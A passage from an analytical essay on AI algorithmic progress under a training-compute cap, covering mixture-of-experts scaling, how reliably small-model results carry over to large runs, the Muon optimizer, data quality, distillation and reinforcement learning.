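A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers of the network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore have many more parameters than a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, without needing much more computation. Gundlach's team did not test the design but took a twofold efficiency gain from the literature. They treated the gain as constant and left the question of whether it changes with scale to later work.

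The first systematic study, by Clark and colleagues in 2022, found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones shrinks as models grow and disappears above a certain size. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion and explains why. Clark's team trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, so the larger models got too little text for their size. Krajewski's team increased the amount of text with model size, and also varied the size of the experts. From more than 100 training runs, they estimate that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this ratio exceeds 40 above 10²⁵ FLOP.

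These numbers may be too high. The fit behind them puts the floor of the loss at 0.47, whereas studies of similar web text usually put it between 1.7 and 2. An incorrect floor distorts the slopes, and the figure for 10²⁵ depends entirely on them.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gain and tests it more directly. The team, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models to compare designs with budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and found that the gain rises with compute as a power law. Their fit predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. They then trained such a model, with 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The first did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. In this case, runs far below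 the target size correctly predicted a gain that grows with scale.

According to the fitted formula, the efficiency gain from this design grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, much more slowly than the Transformer's lead over the LSTM. Most of the benefit is already present in small runs, and the formula still gives a more than fourfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The fits suggest that researchers under a low compute cap would not have missed this method, whereas they would have missed the one in Davidson's hypothetical example.

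*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the saving increases with model size and with the number of experts. However, the computer must store all the experts in memory even when it uses only a few. On a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, the best number of experts is 16 for a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP, but only one (an ordinary dense model) at 10²³ FLOP. A cap on training compute doesn't limit memory, so developers under a cap could keep adding experts as long as their hardware had enough memory.

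The theory is less settled than the measurements. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) sets out conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constant in the scaling law and leave the exponent unchanged. Under those conditions, the gain would be the same at every scale. Whether the gain grows with scale matters little for the historical reconstruction, since the better recipes for using many experts mostly came after 2023. It matters more for a pause, because these recipes are among the most recent large gains, and how their gains change with scale affects how much they would help after the pause.

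### Tests at two model sizes

To test whether efficiency gains depend on model size, Sanderson and colleagues trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each for 50,000 steps. They compared how many steps each method needed to reach the same loss. A gain below 1 means that the method increased the compute needed.

| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
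| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three combined | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention is the paper's example of a method that needs scale. A Transformer has many attention heads, which pick up different relations between words, and each head normally stores its own record of the text. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one record. This reduced the smaller model's efficiency by a third and the larger model's by only 7%. By contrast, layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, helped at both sizes.

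The experiment supports the distinction less well than the paper suggests. The gains the team calls compute-independent fell as the model grew, and the combined gain dropped by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, the gains would disappear at frontier scale, which is hard to believe because developers still use these methods or close relatives of them in large models. The decline is more likely due to the short training runs. The team says a full-size model of this type needs about 600,000 steps to finish learning, twelve times as many as it got in the experiment.

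The results for the larger model are also hard to reconcile. Both attention methods gave a lower final loss than the unmodified model, which should mean a gain of at least 1 under the paper's definition. The main benefit of multi-query attention also comes after training. In the 2019 paper that introduced it, the time to generate a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while training time hardly changed. Multi-query attention becomes more useful as models grow, but it is a weak example of a training gain that grows with scale.

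### How reliable the evidence is

The case for strong scale dependence thus rests mainly on comparing the LSTM with the Transformer. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend five orders of magnitude further, to 10²³. The two lines may not stay straight over that distance.

Gundlach's team tested how much this matters by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had measurements, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the exponent without fixing the curve anywhere in the measured range, the total gain ranged from 17-fold to more than two-million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain each time, so that finding is much more robust than the estimate of the total.

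A second doubt is whether the LSTMs were trained as well as they could have been. Thousands of researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. The team started from a strong 2017 recipe, tuned the learning rate at each size, and removed dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Removing dropout lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size.

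They concede that better settings for LSTMs might still exist. Researchers long thought stochastic gradient descent was unsuited to Transformers, for example, until someone found that small batches of text and high momentum (carrying over much of the previous adjustment to the next step) close most of the performance gap. If similar changes would improve LSTMs, and would help larger models more, the difference in slope would shrink.

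Earlier research is divided on whether the method affects the slope, and there are few known cases of a changed slope. A 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. But studies from 2017 and 2022 found almost no difference in how several architectures respond to more data, and according to much of the theory, the slope depends on the data and hardly at all on the method.

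The researchers also measured only pretraining loss and did not test two important sources of progress, better training data and post-training. Better data could change the slope, and reinforcement learning may scale quite differently from pretraining. The 88% is a share of the methods the team studied, not of everything that has made AI more capable.

The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. As in Byrnes's hypothetical, models that differ only in training compute can seem to show algorithmic progress. In the team's earlier version, the efficiency of an unchanging mixture-of-experts design rises by 63% a year relative to the LSTM. If the mixture-of-experts gain over a dense Transformer is taken as a constant factor of 2, the design's efficiency relative to that Transformer doesn't rise at all. The comparison with the Transformer is the useful one for a pause, because developers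 already have the Transformer and would want to know how far they can improve on it.

### What remains when compute is fixed

Using the earlier version of the MIT results, Forethought estimated that efficiency would have improved 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 in runs that never exceeded 10¹⁸ FLOP, instead of 21,400-fold. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of this smaller gain came from a one-time change, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer.

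Without that switch, the changes left in the current version are the four newer Transformer components (1.33 times combined), mixture of experts (2 times) and the Chinchilla correction (about 1.1 times at this size). Together they multiply to a little under 3 times, or about 1.2 times a year from 2017 to 2023, far below the usual estimates of severalfold a year.

But 10¹⁸ FLOP is a tiny run, and no serious proposal would set a cap so low. At 10²³ FLOP, the Chinchilla correction alone gives about a sevenfold gain, and the same three items together give about a 19-fold gain, or 1.6 times a year. A laboratory held at 10²³ FLOP throughout would have received the full benefit of each discovery at that size as soon as it was made, and would have missed only the extra benefit of using it in larger runs. The 19-fold estimate is conservative because it leaves out data and post-training and assumes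 that mixture of experts gives only a twofold gain.

Whether the laboratory would have made the discoveries is a separate question. Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, argues in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and confirm. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few laboratories do frontier-scale runs. Josephson agreed that this was a fair point but replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now occupy dozens or hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips.

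That reply matters for where a cap would have to be set. A hundred H100s running for a week perform roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP. Runs of that size are large enough to show the advantage of the Transformer, mixture of experts and the Chinchilla recipe, and a cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP would allow them. This is partly a selection effect, because the known methods are the ones researchers could find with the compute they had. These examples therefore don't show how many methods become worthwhile only above 10²⁵ FLOP.

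Methods found under a cap may also give larger efficiency gains once the cap lifts. The gain from a method discovered at 10²⁴ FLOP and later used at 10²⁷ FLOP would double if it scaled like the gain from mixture of experts in the Ant Group fit. It would grow about sevenfold if it scaled like the Transformer's gain over the LSTM.

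## How well results from small models carry over to large ones

The saving from a new method may grow when developers use it in a larger run, but during a pause nobody could do the larger run to check. Researchers would have to extrapolate, as they already do before every frontier run. They fit scaling laws, compare competing methods on small models, and use a rule to carry over settings such as the learning rate to larger models. Companies rely on these techniques for their most expensive runs, so the techniques must work fairly well for the increases in scale that companies now need, but a long pause would require researchers to extrapolate further.

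### Fitting a curve through runs of growing size

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how one developer tests whether results from small models carry over to large ones. The company designed a "scaling ladder" of eight models with the same basic architecture and between 365 million and 35.6 billion active parameters (those that a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token). To test a change, researchers train models of several sizes with it, keeping the number of tokens per parameter constant. They fit a scaling law to the unchanged models and use it to calculate the change's compute-equivalent gain at each size. A change that holds up across sizes becomes part of the baseline for the next test.

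The best-known success of this kind of extrapolation is GPT-4. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. In a smaller test, *ArchSpace* (2026) fitted a scaling law to short runs and then trained one-billion-parameter models on about 13 times more text per parameter than the longest run of that size used in the fit. The predicted losses were also close, about 1% too high.

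Loss falls so slowly with compute that small errors in predicted loss correspond to large errors in compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the scaling law's exponent can be as low as 0.05, in which case a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute. By the same arithmetic, a 1% error in loss corresponds to an error of about 20% in compute. A forecast with a 1% error in loss is accurate enough to plan a large run, but it can't show whether a new method will save 10% of the compute unless the forecasts for the old and new methods are wrong by about the same amount.

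Extending the curve also means assuming that the large run will resemble the small ones in everything but size, and often it doesn't. Microsoft AI tests most changes to its architecture at 100 to 200 tokens per parameter but trains its main models at 500 to 1,000. A difference in this ratio can change which method works best. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that Muon was the best optimizer with moderate amounts of text, but that two others, SOAP and Kron, overtook it when each model got eight times the Chinchilla amount.

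Stopping a test early is risky too. Developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times during that phase. A researcher who compared unfinished runs to save compute could easily pick the wrong optimizer.

Some gains follow no trend that can be extrapolated to larger models. For example, Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only at one model size. Testing at several sizes that are far enough apart should reveal such gains.

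### Carrying over the learning rate

A learning rate that works well for a small model usually doesn't work well for a large one, and trying ten learning rates on a frontier run would be too expensive. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a rule for adjusting the learning rate as a model gets wider. It is meant to make each training step change every layer's output by about the same amount, whatever the model's width.

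Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its $d_{in}$ inputs. AdamW, long the standard optimizer, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. These small moves tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the output changes by an amount proportional to $\eta \, d_{in}$. To keep that change constant, the learning rate has to follow

$\eta \propto 1/d_{in}$

and a model 16 times wider needs a learning rate 16 times smaller. Qiu and colleagues work out the equivalent rule for newer optimizers. For Muon, the learning rate should follow $\sqrt{d_{out}/d_{in}}$, where $d_{out}$ is the number of outputs. In the hidden layers both widths grow together, so the learning rate can stay the same. Somebody who applied AdamW's rule to Muon would therefore train large models with far too low a learning rate and might conclude that Muon doesn't scale.

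The derivation of μP assumes that width goes to infinity while the number of training steps stays fixed, but developers train larger models for longer. Qiu's team found that the rule worked much better than leaving the learning rate unchanged, though for some optimizers the best rate kept drifting as models grew, until the team added further corrections. They also cite larger experiments with Adam in which μP set the learning rate considerably too high, and they advise more careful study when width changes by more than a factor of ten.

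Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, also complicates the move from small models to large ones. The theory behind μP implies that it should stay constant as width increases, but in the experiments it worked best when it was inversely proportional to width. Qiu's team list the reason as an open question.

Researchers can also measure the best settings at several small sizes and extrapolate them directly. Wen's team did this for 12 combinations of model size and amount of text, then predicted the settings for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. A full search at that size improved the loss by no more than 0.003. Extrapolation was less accurate for the much smaller models in *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026). Settings extrapolated from models with 1.9 and 3.9 million active parameters were 1.3 to 1.5 times the best value at 15 million. This error raised the loss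 by up to 0.002 bits per byte of text, at a size where the two methods being compared differed by only 0.005.

### Muon after the speedrun

Muon is the best example of a method that started in small training runs and was later used in very large ones. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the speedrun's 124-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and record holders needed less. Xin notes that Microsoft has since used Muon for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Universal scaling law* (2026) reports that 80 billion of them are active and that the model was trained on 50 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, that training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three million times the speedrun figure. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used a variant of Muon earlier.

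AdamW adjusts each weight separately, using the recent history of that weight's gradient (the direction and size of change that would lower the loss). Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the proposed change so that a few directions don't dominate it. This takes some extra computation, but the model learns more from each token.

Developers' use of Muon in such expensive runs is good evidence that it works at scale. It doesn't show how much Muon saves there, and published measurements of the savings differ.

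| Comparison with AdamW | Model size | Compute or token saving |
|---|---|---|
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) | 100 million to 4 billion | 10% to 15% fewer tokens |
| Wen and colleagues (2025) | 0.1 to 1.2 billion | About 1.3× to 1.4×, falling to 1.1× |
| Qiu and colleagues (2025) | 190 million to 1.4 billion | Steady at about 1.4× |
| Wen and colleagues (2026), modified Muon | 1.2 billion | 1.2× to 1.3× |

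The study by Wen and colleagues gives the most reason to doubt that results from small models carry over to large ones. They compared 11 optimizers on models of four sizes and tuned each one separately, because earlier comparisons had often used a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast, a gain as large as many new optimizers had claimed. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as efficient as a properly tuned AdamW, and the advantage of the best ones fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters.

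Qiu and colleagues reply that the advantage shrinks because researchers scale the settings incorrectly. They tuned each optimizer on a model of 190 million parameters, then set the learning rate for larger models using μP and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. The advantage of Muon and two similar optimizers stayed near 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters. It quickly disappeared when they left the settings unchanged as models grew. Muon's advantage was below 1.1 times for the largest model when they scaled its settings by the rule that suits AdamW.

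The first team suggests a similar cause in its follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). The team argues that weight decay matters mainly because it controls how large the weights become, and so how far each step turns them. When they fixed the size of each weight matrix and each update directly, Muon kept a 20% to 30% advantage at 1.2 billion parameters, and the advantage grew with longer training. The best learning rate also shifted less with model size, by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2 to 4.

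The team then trained eight-billion-parameter models, slightly larger than the size at which the earlier scaling law predicted Muon would fall behind. The modified Muon's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The team chose the settings for both runs by hand, so the size of the gap isn't reliable, and they had changed the optimizer since making the forecast. Still, a laboratory that had trusted the earlier trend would have dropped a line of research that proved worth pursuing.

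The more optimistic estimates also differ on the size of the gain. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) also uses μP, over a wider range of sizes, and finds a token saving of only 10% to 15%. Qiu's team mention another study that found a steady twofold gain. Differences in batch size, data and tuning probably explain much of the gap.

Xin shows how a lack of tuning can make an advantage that grows with model size appear to shrink. The experiment compared ordinary Muon with a version that varies weight decay during training. With the same settings for both, the new version seemed to save a third of the compute (a gain of 1.52 times), and its advantage shrank as models grew. After Xin tuned both versions, about 90% of the advantage disappeared at the smallest size, leaving a gain of 1.03 times. The remaining advantage grew by about 40% over an eightfold increase in active parameters.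 However, the models were very small, and Xin ran each setting only once at the two larger sizes.

Almost none of this needed frontier-scale training. By the same rule of thumb, the eight-billion-parameter runs took less than 10²² FLOP each, so researchers could have made the same progress in resolving the dispute under a cap of 10²³ FLOP. The cap would have ruled out the MAI-Base-2 run, which showed that Muon works in a model of that size.

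### Choosing training data with small models

Developers also use small models to decide what text to train on. They train one small model on each candidate dataset and usually assume the dataset that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one.

Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide (2025) to measure how often that assumption holds. As *Universal scaling law* describes, they trained models of ten sizes on each of 25 datasets and released the results, including about 20,000 saved checkpoints. When they used models of 150 million parameters to predict which of two datasets would be better at one billion parameters, they were right about 80% of the time. The larger models take about 44 times as much compute, because compute grows with the square of model size when tokens per parameter are held fixed.

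If a laboratory used small models to make ten choices between datasets, and each choice had an independent 80% chance of being right, it would get all ten right only 11% of the time and would get two wrong on average. Many of these mistakes would probably do little harm, because datasets that small models rank in the wrong order are often close in quality.

Filtering training data can help at one model size and hurt at another. Companies discard most of the web text they collect because they believe a model learns more from good text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on random samples of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and on filtered versions of those samples. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. The models ranged from 15 million to seven billion parameters, and training often repeated the same text many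 times.

The smallest model did worse when trained on the raw text than on four of the five filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more also did worse at first, but eventually did better on the raw text than on any filtered version. The team also added documents with the words in random order. These hurt the smallest model, but moderate amounts helped a 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion tokens of training. They think a large model has enough capacity to keep bad text from interfering with what it learns from good text, and can still learn something from the bad text.

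This result is a weaker warning against trusting small experiments than it appears, because raw text won only when the model was large for the amount of text available and could go over it repeatedly. Before raw text beat text from a standard filter, a one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, about three passes over two billion, and about ten over ten billion. Mohri and colleagues project that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the reversal would come near 10³⁰ FLOP. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the projection is right, filtering would still help in a run a thousand times larger than that.

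The projection covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text, so it could easily be wrong by a few orders of magnitude. How strict a filter should be may also change long before using no filter becomes best. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found this with models trained on pairs of images and captions. With the least compute, keeping only the top 10% to 20% of the data worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. With up to 20 times more compute, looser filters did better because strict ones made the models repeat the best examples too many times. After a pause, developers would probably still want to filter their data but might need to loosen the filters they had tuned under the cap.

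The best design also depends on which resource is scarce. Microsoft AI tested a design with experts in every layer and one shared expert. It was 3% more efficient in FLOP than the design the company chose, but 18% less efficient in training time, so the company rejected it. A developer facing a legal limit on FLOP might choose the rejected design, then have to reconsider when the limit ended.

### From lower loss to useful abilities

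The abilities people care about are harder to forecast than loss. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a task. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the task about 35% of the time. A researcher who tests only small models sees scores near zero and has little to fit a curve to, even though the models' success rate per step is improving steadily.

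OpenAI also predicted, with some success, the share of problems GPT-4 would solve on part of a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The prediction covered only a selected set of problems from one test, and the gap in compute was a tenth of the gap across which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss.

Lower loss doesn't reliably identify the better model when two methods are close. In the Wen team's experiments at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, but AdamW averaged 67.15 on ten standard tests and Muon 66.98. The difference is too small to mean much. The 10% saving had not visibly improved what the model could do, although in the smaller models, scores on one of the tests had followed loss closely.

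*ArchSpace* gives a similar example. In one set of pretraining runs, every recipe finished with a loss within 1% of the best, but the recipe with the lowest loss did not score highest on the project's main set of tests. The models were all the same size, so extrapolating to a larger model did not cause the mismatch.

Fine-tuning can again change how optimizers rank. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that whether Muon or AdamW does better after fine-tuning depends on how much text the models were pretrained on. A laboratory that chooses an optimizer based on short pretraining runs could therefore choose the wrong one for the model it eventually fine-tunes and releases. Reinforcement learning has its own transfer problems.

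### What developers say about failed ideas

Researchers at large laboratories say fairly consistently that many results that look promising in small models don't hold up in larger ones. Microsoft AI writes that the apparent benefits of new methods and datasets "often diminish as the compute budget increases", and says this is why it tests every change at several sizes. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good only at small scale.

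Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that researchers test long lists of ideas on increasingly large models and try to work out why some fail. They can never be sure that a trend will continue, and a change that helps a small model may harm a large one. Douglas gave this as one reason to keep training large models. A team that works only at small scale could keep making its small models more efficient while moving away from methods that would work at the frontier.

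That last worry matters most for a long pause. Each new method is tuned to work with the methods already in the baseline, so an early mistake can affect every later choice. Microsoft AI found this kind of dependence in mixture-of-experts models, where the best way to spread tokens evenly among the experts could depend on whether the system was allowed to drop tokens when an expert was full, even if it dropped very few. If a laboratory spent three years building on a choice like that and it failed in larger runs, the laboratory might have to redo much of the later work.

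None of these people gives a failure rate. "Many ideas fail" could mean half of them or nearly all, and the failures could occur at ten times the size of the first test or at ten thousand times. Companies also have no reason to publish their failed ideas, since that would save their competitors the trouble of testing them. The testimony is good evidence that large tests are necessary, but it tells us little about what share of a stockpile of ideas would pass them.

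### Must the test come within two orders of magnitude?

Some people go further and conclude that developers can show that a method works only by testing it within about a factor of 100 of the compute of the run that will use it. If they are right, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent anyone from showing that a method works for runs larger than 10²⁶ FLOP. The factor of 100 is a guess from outside the frontier companies, but Microsoft's ladder is roughly consistent with it. At 100 tokens per parameter, the smallest model on the ladder takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the two largest take 3 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³. The two largest are within a factor of about 20 of the main training phase of Microsoft's final model, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

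Critics of this view reply that its strong form would make all past progress irrelevant to larger models. The Transformer first beat older systems in training runs of around 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. If results had no bearing on runs more than a hundred times larger, nothing learned from those runs would matter for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet developers still use Transformers and other methods that started at small scale. Today's frontier isn't special either, since it will look small in a few years.

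Defenders can answer that old gains carried over because developers confirmed them again at each new size as the frontier grew. Muon's history fits this account. It went from the speedrun to MAI-Base-2 in about two years, but developers tested it in many runs of intermediate size along the way. A pause would prevent the later runs in a sequence like that.

The Transformer and Muon show that a method developed in small runs can work at a million times the compute. But their success doesn't show that anyone could have picked them out from the small runs alone, because the methods that failed at larger scales have been forgotten. A stockpile of methods built under a cap would include some that scale and some that don't, and researchers could not fully separate them until the cap ended.

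Once a pause ended, laboratories could probably tell quite quickly which of their new methods work at scale. Suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP ends and a laboratory wants to train a model with 10²⁷. Test runs of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would add only 11% to the compute. On a cluster that could finish the main run in 100 days, the tests would take about one day and ten days if they used the chips as efficiently as the main run. The laboratory would need several rounds of tests to find out which methods had failed, and it might not have such a cluster ready. Even so, the two-orders-of-magnitude rule would delay the use of a stockpile of new methods by months, and would not make the stockpile worthless.

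### How far above a cap small runs can be trusted

Developers can predict loss well beyond the scale of their test runs. The GPT-4 prediction covered four orders of magnitude of compute, enough to go from a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to a run of 10²⁸. That result applies to a recipe that the developer has already fitted and scales up by known rules. A smooth curve can still lead developers to waste compute, as Kaplan's misjudged balance between model size and training text shows. When the recipe has changed in many ways during the pause, one or two orders of magnitude is a safer limit for extrapolation. For example, the Ant Group team's successful forecast for mixture-of-experts models went about 30 times beyond its largest test runs.

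Rankings of methods are reliable over a shorter range of compute, and that range depends on how much the methods differ. A method that reduces the compute needed by a factor of five or ten will probably still be ahead at 10²⁶ FLOP if researchers have tested it at several sizes up to 10²⁴. Most single improvements save only 10% to 40%, and it is uncertain whether they would stay ahead after even a tenfold increase in compute unless researchers know how to scale their settings. The forecast that Muon would fall behind AdamW covered only a sixfold increase in model size, or about a 34-fold increase in compute. Research under a cap could extend this range, because better rules for scaling settings come mostly from small runs.

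A large model's useful abilities are the hardest thing to predict from smaller models. From runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could be fairly confident that a model trained with ten times the compute would be better overall, and could perhaps predict its scores on tests where smaller models already do reasonably well. Beyond that, the accuracy of forecasts depends heavily on the test, and loss is a poor guide to which of two similar recipes will produce the more useful model. A developer leaving a pause would therefore have a good idea of how well its first large model would predict text, but a much weaker idea of what it could do.

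## Gains from data, distillation and reinforcement learning

Unless the pause forbids it, a developer that may not train a larger model could still train its existing frontier models on better data, use them to teach smaller models, and put them through more reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence on algorithmic progress so far concerns pretraining loss, which these methods may hardly change.

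### How much of past progress came from data

Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold every year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs aren't very different. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap, and credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this.

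Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now use heavily processed text, much of it synthetic (written by other models) and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Companies also pay a great deal for data. Surge AI, a data seller, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025, and Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated tasks for reinforcement learning.

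The spending shows that companies value data, but not how much compute the data saves. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts that better data must be improving the best models but doesn't estimate by how much. Byrnes expects the benefit to appear in benchmarks and practical use, probably not in how well a model predicts text. If so, the MIT experiments on the Transformer and the LSTM would have missed most of it, because they measured loss. Ho has a different doubt, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

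In September 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and co-author Han, compared the gains from newer training data with those from newer model recipes. They chose one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest size, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed to reach the same score 12-fold, while switching recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

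Patel and Han put the combined improvement at 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate data and recipe gains would give 44-fold, so much of the gain seems to overlap when measured in compute. They still describe the two sources of progress as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores.

Patel and Han acknowledge that their experiment has limits. Clean text probably helps small models more than large ones, as the filtering experiments suggested. Many changes to model recipes also matter because they keep very large runs from breaking down, which is not a concern for small runs. The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older text it replaced, probably because such material hardly helps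 with multiple-choice questions in plain English. Most of the newer collections are selections from the same web crawl, which limits how much developers can improve them. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or new material written by experts, which now receive much of the spending.

Gundlach partly disagrees with the data view and thinks that how developers use text matters more than its quality. Gundlach suspects that better quality alone, with the amount of text fixed, has given a two- to fourfold saving since GPT-2. The total saving in text was only three- to fourfold for the largest GPT-2, compared with tenfold for the smallest. This also hints that data gains shrink as models get larger, although OpenAI's choices for the small model were also further from optimal. Gundlach agrees more with the data view on specialized tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

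Work on data would be among the easiest research to continue under a cap. Researchers can compare datasets fairly well using small models, and collecting data takes no training compute. But better pretraining data mainly helps models trained from scratch, and under a cap those would be small. Adding the same material to a finished model is harder. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes teaching a pretrained model new knowledge from a small, specialized collection as highly data-inefficient.

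For existing frontier models, worked solutions and tasks for reinforcement learning would be more useful data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of records of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such bottlenecks would slow a rapid acceleration in AI but not stop it. A pause of several years would give companies time to collect much of this data, and they could use it as soon as the cap ended.

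### What distillation can and cannot do

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That looks like a 33-fold efficiency gain only when the teacher's training compute is excluded.

The Chinese company DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained several open models on 800,000 samples produced with R1, its large reasoning model. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, against 9.3% for OpenAI's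 GPT-4o.

This kind of training takes little compute. If the samples averaged 10,000 tokens, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, far below the cap in any serious proposal.

A student that only copies its teacher can't learn to do what the teacher can't. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and all of DeepSeek's students scored less. DeepSeek also concludes that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. During a pause, cheap models would keep closing in on the best existing model, which would matter a great deal to anyone worried about who has access to dangerous capabilities. Once they matched that model, they could no longer improve by copying, because there would be no stronger teacher.

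Synthetic data can make a new model better than its teacher if the data is better than the teacher's usual answers. R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, solved 77.9% of the AIME problems when it answered once, but 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. A developer could train a new model on those majority answers, or on solutions checked by a program, to make it succeed more often on the first attempt. The improvement would come from the extra attempts and the checking, which makes the method similar to reinforcement learning.

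Taking a majority vote among a model's answers also improves results without training. Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed such methods in 2023, along with prompting, tools and cheap fine-tuning, and estimated that most improved performance on suitable tasks more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A cap on training runs would leave these methods legal. Their main drawback is that a user who wants sixteen attempts has to pay for all sixteen every time.

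### Reinforcement learning needs some success to start from

DeepSeek's training method shows why the strength of the base model matters. The model attempts each question 16 times, and a program or rule gives each attempt a reward, mostly for a correct final answer. The weight that attempt $i$ gets in training is

$A_i = \dfrac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 attempts. Training makes attempts with a positive weight more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question.

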